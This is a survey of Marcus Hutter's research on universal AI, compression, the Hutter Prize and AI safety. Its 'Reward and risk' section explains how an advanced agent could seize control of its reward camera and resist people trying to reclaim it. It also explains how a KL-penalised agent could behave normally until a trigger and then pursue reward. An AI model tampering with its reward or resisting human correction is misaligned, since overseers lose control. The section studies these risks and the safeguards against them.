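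In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) found a simpler agent, which uses Thompson sampling, a method dating from 1933. The agent picks one possible environment at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that environment. It acts as if that environment were the true one for long enough to cover most of the reward it cares about, then updates its beliefs and draws again.

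Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the intuition. If the drawn environment predicts more reward than the true one yields, the agent loses confidence in it. If an environment predicts too little, the agent learns this when it acts on a more optimistic one and earns more than expected. With the dogmatic prior, the agent would usually draw the world in which pressing right is punished, and so press left. Sooner or later it would draw a different world, press right, and discover that there was no punishment.

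The theorem guarantees that, in any environment in the class, the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best achievable reward shrinks to zero, but it gives no rate. The agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become less and less likely.

The guarantee is weakest where mistakes are permanent. If the punishing world is real, the agent loses all its future reward by trying the right button. After that, no action is better than any other, so the agent counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledged this and added that such an agent has to explore every trap, because it might contain "hidden treasure". They showed that the agent's average reward approaches that of a fully informed agent, but only for environments that allow recovery from mistakes.

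Even harmless exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose that one slot machine always pays 0.99, one of a hundred others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, a sufficiently impatient Bayesian agent stays with the 0.99 machine and earns 1 less in total than it would have by always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 50 empty machines before it finds the best one, so it earns about 50 less.

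### Students, honours and conferences

Lattimore worked mainly on what optimal behaviour can mean for an agent that does not know its environment. He wrote three papers with Hutter for a single conference in 2011, according to ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* page. One of them, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no deterministic agent can be certain to converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Elliot Catt, a later student, worked with Michael Cohen and Hutter on a 2019 paper that showed that a randomised agent can. Lattimore, Catt and Veness all later joined DeepMind.

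Two of the students became prominent in AI safety. Leike co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent systems and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Tom Everitt, who joined DeepMind, used Hutter's framework to study how agents might tamper with their rewards or goals. In the 2016 paper *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Hutter and two others examined whether an agent able to rewrite itself would change its own goals. They found that it has no reason to if it foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present goals.

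That paper won the Kurzweil Prize at the 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Thompson sampling paper won the best student paper award at that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter won an AI Alignment Prize for a paper on how reward-maximising agents can go wrong. The IJCAI-JAIR prize committee had recognised the Monte Carlo AIXI paper in 2014. In 2006 Hutter won the Lindley Prize, which The Conversation describes as an award for innovative Bayesian research, for a method outside this line of work that fits step-shaped functions to noisy data.

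Hutter found an audience for general theories of intelligence at the AGI conferences, a yearly series that began in 2008. He edited the proceedings of the 2010 meeting in Lugano with Eric Baum and Emanuel Kitzelmann. In a paper presented at the 2014 conference, he and Peter Sunehag, a researcher in his group, anticipated the problems caused by badly chosen universal machines.

### The Hutter Prize

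In 2006 Hutter launched a contest, with a €50,000 fund, to compress the first 100 megabytes of an English Wikipedia file. He runs it with Matt Mahoney and James Bowery. The compression must be lossless, meaning that the program restores the original file exactly.

In the contest's list of questions and answers, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter justifies the task by the link between compression and prediction. The digits 14159… look random, and only someone who notices that they come from π can shorten or continue them. In practice, a compressor predicts each piece of text from what came before and uses few bits for pieces it gave a high probability. A word given a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a word given a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10.

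Good prediction requires something like understanding. Hutter illustrates this with a passage about web documents that has twelve words missing. Simple pattern matching can fill some of the gaps, but to fill another, the reader has to count the two items that follow.

The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. The program's size counts because an entrant could otherwise store the Wikipedia text in the program and submit an empty archive.

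In 2020 Hutter increased the contest's file size and prize fund tenfold, to one gigabyte and €500,000. *Hutter Prize Goes Big* (Bowery, 2020) described the new file as roughly the amount a person can read in a lifetime. Hutter also began to require public source code. Alexander Rhatushnyak had won all four earlier awards without releasing his, which made him hard to beat.

Entrants receive €5,000 for each 1% they cut from the record, with a minimum improvement of 1%, and the €500,000 fund stays the same after each award. According to the contest page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record in April 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024, improving the previous record by 1.59% and earning €7,950. The record has fallen by 5% since 2019, about the 1% a year that Hutter expected. The current record equals 0.89 bits per character.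 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At the lower figure, the compressed file would be 75 megabytes.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that the contest has had almost no visible influence on AI because its rules exclude the large models behind recent progress. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size, but the contest file is only one gigabyte.

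Hutter answers that entrants need not submit a trained network. The compressor can start with an untrained one, which takes little code to describe, and train it on the text while compressing it. The decompressor repeats this training on the text it has already restored, so it arrives at the same network without storing it. Neural networks trained this way have beaten the leading conventional compressors, but they were too slow for the Hutter Prize, which allows about 50 hours on the test machine, 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processors. Hutter defends these limits by arguing that the contest should reward ideas and stay open to people with ordinary computers.

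This answers the objection about size but not the one about computing power, since large language models get their abilities from far more text and processing than the rules permit. The essay proposes instead to let models train on anything and then score their predictions of future Wikipedia edits. Hutter rejects separate test texts because a model may already have seen them in training, but a model could not have seen edits that were written after it was trained.

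## DeepMind and AIXI Labs, 2019–2026

Hutter moved to DeepMind in London in 2019. His homepage lists him as a senior staff researcher there and an honorary professor in ANU's computer science school. AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit, also named him as its research director in an August 2026 job notice. "Honorary professor" is the current description of his ANU position, but an old copy of his Wikipedia article describes him as on leave from his professorship there, and the short biography on his homepage still has plain "Professor". He holds the AIXI Labs role in addition to the other two, since he still signed a September 2026 paper as a member of Google DeepMind and ANU.

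### Solomonoff's method in neural networks

Much of Hutter's DeepMind work connects his theory to neural networks through the idea behind the Hutter Prize that a program which predicts well also compresses well. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), Grégoire Delétang, Hutter and ten colleagues used language models as compressors. Although Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was trained mainly on text, it compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

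These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so with its size included it would beat PNG only on more than 900 gigabytes of images. It would lose badly under the Hutter Prize rules. The result matters as evidence that a model trained on text can predict very different data, not as a practical way to store photographs.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and nine colleagues tried to train neural networks to do Solomonoff induction directly. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained the networks to predict the next symbol of the output. If the programs are chosen by coin flips, their outputs follow Solomonoff's weighting $M$, so a network that minimizes its average prediction loss on them must reproduce his predictions. The trained networks only approximated those predictions,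 on programs with limited running time. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

Self-AIXI, a self-predicting agent from 2023, replaces part of planning with prediction. It calculates how much reward each available action would bring if it later behaved as it predicts, and takes the best one. It then uses each choice as new data for predicting its own behavior.

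The same year, Laurent Orseau, Hutter and Levi Lelis won a distinguished paper award at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) for work on Levin tree search. They replaced the neural network with context models, which made the training problem convex. This meant that training couldn't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best solution, and it let them prove that training converges. Once trained, their program could solve Rubik's Cube by searching only a few hundred positions.

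*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) argues that a network can imitate Solomonoff induction almost perfectly on average and still predict some sources badly. A source that takes $K$ bits to describe appears in training with a frequency of about $2^{-K}$, so large errors on it barely raise the network's average loss. If that loss exceeds the ideal by $\eta$ bits, the total squared error on the source can be of the order of $\eta\,2^{K}$. For a 20-bit source and an excess of 0.001 bits, that is about 1,000. The error can be larger when an agent uses the network, because the agent's choices affect which situations it encounters. If it enters a branch ten times as often in use as in training, the possible error there grows tenfold. A planner also tends to seek out branches whose value its model overestimates.

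*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which has fourteen authors including Hutter and Legg, treats AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence and the training of a huge predictor on internet text as a limited approximation of universal compression. On this view, adding explicit planning to such a predictor would give a general agent, and the paper finds no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking today's methods as far as superintelligence. It also calls these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and concedes that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern progress. That is fair, since engineers built large predictors without the theory, although it gives a reason why such predictors might generalise.

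### No free lunch

Hutter returned to the justification of induction in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026). The paper begins with an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers start again at 0 after 18. An unknown function gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it gives 0 for 0, from the rule $f(x)=x$. The rule $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fits the same three points but gives 9 for 0. Of all the functions that fit, exactly one nineteenth give each possible answer, so the data alone provide no reason to prefer any answer.

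Past experience doesn't help, because expecting the kinds of rule that worked before to work again is itself a prediction. Evolution doesn't help either, because it also has to start with some bias. If nature began with creatures that embodied every possible function in equal numbers, those that survived three days of tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

Solomonoff's preference for short programs is such a bias, but a program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the machine access to all the information the predictor already has, which they call its vantage point. They prove that another method can outpredict this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the method's code already contains information about the data. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would predict them better,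 but nobody could write it before the results were known.

This claim is more modest than Hutter's statement in a 2020 interview that Solomonoff's theory essentially solves the problem of induction. The theorem gives a reason for choosing one machine over another, which was missing when he and Leike found their bad priors in 2015, but it doesn't show that the future will be predictable. It is also about prediction, whereas the dogmatic agent of 2015 failed because it did not explore enough.

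### Agents inside their world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so no environment it considers can contain AIXI, either as itself or as an opponent. An obvious repair is to have the agent predict the whole history of its actions and observations with one universal distribution. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved that this version fails in ways that critics had previously only asserted. Suwandi infers that when language models learn from whole transcripts, predicting actions and responses together does not guarantee good predictions of how the world will respond to a chosen action.

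Hutter wrote a second 2025 paper, about AIXI's probabilities, with Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student he co-advised. The probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent's life ends, or as ignorance about what comes next. They worked out how an agent should value its future under each reading.

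When two agents in a game try to predict each other, each must also predict the other's predictions, and so on without end. Bayesian players can learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability to what the other actually does. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet because a player that calculates the best response to a set of strategies usually falls outside that set. In 2025, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor constructed a set that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the set. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

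Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, again including Hutter, combined this device with Self-AIXI's self-prediction in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the rational choice under standard game theory. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the players are identical copies of one program, they will choose alike, so either both get 3 or both get 1. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will therefore cooperate.

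A preference for simple explanations favours this kind of reasoning. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones, because much of one agent's description also fits the other. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such agents settle into a state in which each plays nearly its best response to its own beliefs. The agents may still be wrong about how alike they are. The theorem also doesn't settle the old dispute in decision theory over whether one ought to cooperate with a copy at all.

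### Reward and risk

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter asked what runaway growth in machine intelligence would be like, and paid much less attention to how humans might control it. One of his scenarios, which Genewein and colleagues retell, is a society of digital minds that live in a virtual world and want ever more computing power from the physical one. Death matters little to them, since a backup can restore anyone. As their world speeds up, they may see the outside world slow down rather than notice an explosion. Elsewhere that year, he asked whether a robot with an AIXI brain would manipulate or threaten its teacher, but left the question open.

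In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. From its experience, the agent can hypothesize that its reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so past data can't show which hypothesis is right.

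A capable agent will think of both hypotheses and can easily test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward goes up, which shows that it depends on what the camera sees. From then on, the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees and protecting that control against any disturbance, including people who try to take the camera back. Using more energy and materials can always make the reward a little more secure. Cohen and colleagues conclude that catastrophe is likely if the agent is strong enough to win this contest with people.

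The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a human, plans rationally under uncertainty, expects to lose little by running the experiment, and has enough possible actions to take control. The most disputable assumption is that the agent starts without a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues had no proof of this. They also pointed to designs that violate at least one assumption, such as an agent that cares only about rewards in the near future or one that imitates people.

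In *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024), Cohen and Hutter argued that even a very advanced AI trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. They answered six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the AI taking control of the whole to pursue its own goals.

Companies often train a model to imitate people and then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing too far from what the original imitator would have done. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued that this penalty can fail to constrain the agent. Suppose the imitator is a Bayesian model of a trusted person. It has no data on what the person does in an unprecedented situation, so it must assign some probability to every simple possibility, including "behave normally until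 this event happens, then do whatever maximises reward". The length of that plan's description limits the total penalty for following it, however long the agent does so. The agent may also be able to bring about the unprecedented event itself.

Cohen and colleagues thought current systems were too weak to show this exact failure, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the problem could matter in practice. They proposed an imitator that is pessimistic under uncertainty. It takes each action only with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it, and otherwise asks for help. The remedy is still theoretical, and it requires a person to be available to answer.

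Hutter's published view of the danger has become more definite since 2012, though it applies to only some designs. Cohen was the first author of all three papers, so they are weaker evidence of Hutter's own view. Hutter used milder words in the abstract of his keynote at the 2024 Australian AI Safety Forum, "ASI Safety via AIXI". He called very intelligent agents "a potential hazard" unless their goals align with those of humans, and presented AIXI as a way to study the problem rigorously.

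### A textbook, a hub and a laboratory

In May 2024 Hutter published *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* with David Quarel and Elliot Catt. Unlike the 2005 book, which was for specialists, it is suitable for undergraduates late in their degrees and starts with a long chapter on the mathematics they need. Its roughly 500 pages include the approximation of AIXI with context trees and Monte Carlo search, with algorithms for readers to program and experimental results to compare with their own. The last part discusses whether anyone can build superintelligent agents, whether someone inevitably will, and what might follow.

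Hutter lists two further ventures under 2025 on his homepage, AIXI Labs and a community hub for universal AI. The hub was his idea. More students were asking him for supervision than he could take on, and he wanted the hub to put them in touch with other senior researchers, hold regular meetings between conferences and perhaps fund some independent work. Wyeth built most of the website, and Boumediene Hamzi, a mathematician who had written with Hutter on machine learning, organised the community and planned a reading group on the textbook.

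AIXI Labs has a core team of three: Wyeth as founder and executive director, Hutter as research director and Aram Ebtekar as founding research scientist. Its funding comes from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute and from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Wyeth and Ebtekar set out two aims in the team's announcement. The team wants to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence threatens human survival, and to develop safeguards for variants of AIXI and then test those safeguards on agents built from language models. They hope a stronger case would help justify a pause in development if alignment turns out to be very hard.

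One model for such safeguards is Golden Handcuffs, an agent that Ebtekar and Cohen described in 2026. It predicts pessimistically and hands control to a human mentor when its expected reward crosses a threshold. Suwandi examined the effect of replacing the ideal predictor with an approximate one. When the expected reward is close to the threshold, a small error can change whether the agent hands over control. A more cautious threshold can ensure that the agent hands over whenever the ideal agent would. But the agent may still not avoid every disaster that the ideal agent avoids, so the original guarantees don't automatically apply.

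The team's programme is based on the belief that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. A critic objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI maximises reward, whereas engineers use reward as a signal to try to get the behaviour they want, and they keep changing their methods when the signal fails. They therefore train on human text first and then reward short, separate tasks that a person or program can judge. An agent that ignores what its teachers mean would be a poor guide to systems that people select for responding to what their teachers mean.

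Wyeth and Ebtekar concede that their belief about convergence needs a more rigorous argument. Wyeth himself makes a weaker claim, which he holds provisionally, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence, chiefly how to teach an agent to act for us without its corrupting the teaching. When responding to a related doubt about whether any real system approximates AIXI, they said that language models are the best approximation known, but that they would not advocate training them to be more like AIXI and if anything would advise against it. This is a reasonable defence of using AIXI to look for problems, but it doesn't answer the critic's main point, because whether those problems appear in practice depends on how engineers continue to use reward, and the experiments on language models will have to show whether they do.

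### Two books for a wider public

Hutter announced two books in 2026. The one on AI consciousness, which he lists as having fourteen authors, is very probably *From cacophony to hierarchy*, by Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026). Hutter is the sixth of its fourteen authors, and eight of them, including Legg, are from Google DeepMind. The order of names doesn't show what Hutter contributed, and not all the authors share every view in it.

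Chandaria and colleagues ask which features of a system consciousness depends on, leaving aside what consciousness is. Theories disagree about the level at which to look: outward behaviour, computation, the physical pattern of causes, the workings of a living body, or the body together with its surroundings. The researchers give each level a probability of being the one that matters, combine these probabilities with evidence about the system, and calculate an overall probability that the system is capable of consciousness. For current language models, the result ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. That range is too wide to be an estimate, and they don't offer it as one, but it shows how much of the disagreement comes from people's theories and how little the evidence so far constrains those theories.

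Hutter wrote the other book, *Job-Less Utopia*, alone and calls it his first generally accessible one. It contains thirteen theses. According to the publisher's description, which a reader copied into the forum thread *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter*, he argues that machines that can make more machines will push the cost of most goods close to zero. He expects that new jobs will not replace the old ones this time, and that governments that insist on full employment will only create useless work. He proposes a guaranteed income instead, financed by several taxes, including a "bullshit tax" on socially wasteful jobs. Legislators would set the triggers for its three phases in advance. He expects working democracies to move towards redistribution as people who have lost their jobs become a majority of voters, and he regards the loss of meaning without work as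 a passing cultural problem.

In the book, Hutter thanks Claude, Anthropic's language model, as a diligent editor that polished his English, and says he reviewed and approved all the text. Fernando Borretti (2026), in *Review: Job-Less Utopia*, judges that AI wrote nearly every sentence. He treats the acknowledgement as an admission of this, though Hutter credits Claude only with editing. Borretti also complains of needless tables and classifications, and found Hutter's 2005 book far more readable.

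Borretti's political criticism is more serious. He accepts most of the economics and thinks much of it obvious. But workers have had political power partly because they could strike and because armies needed them, and full automation removes both sources of power. Hutter acknowledges this and suggests that the threat of revolt could still restrain rulers, but grants that autonomous weapons would weaken the threat. He also points to past democracies that survived great shocks, but most of their citizens were still economically necessary. The guaranteed income depends on voters being able to enforce it, and Borretti finds no convincing account in the book of how they would.
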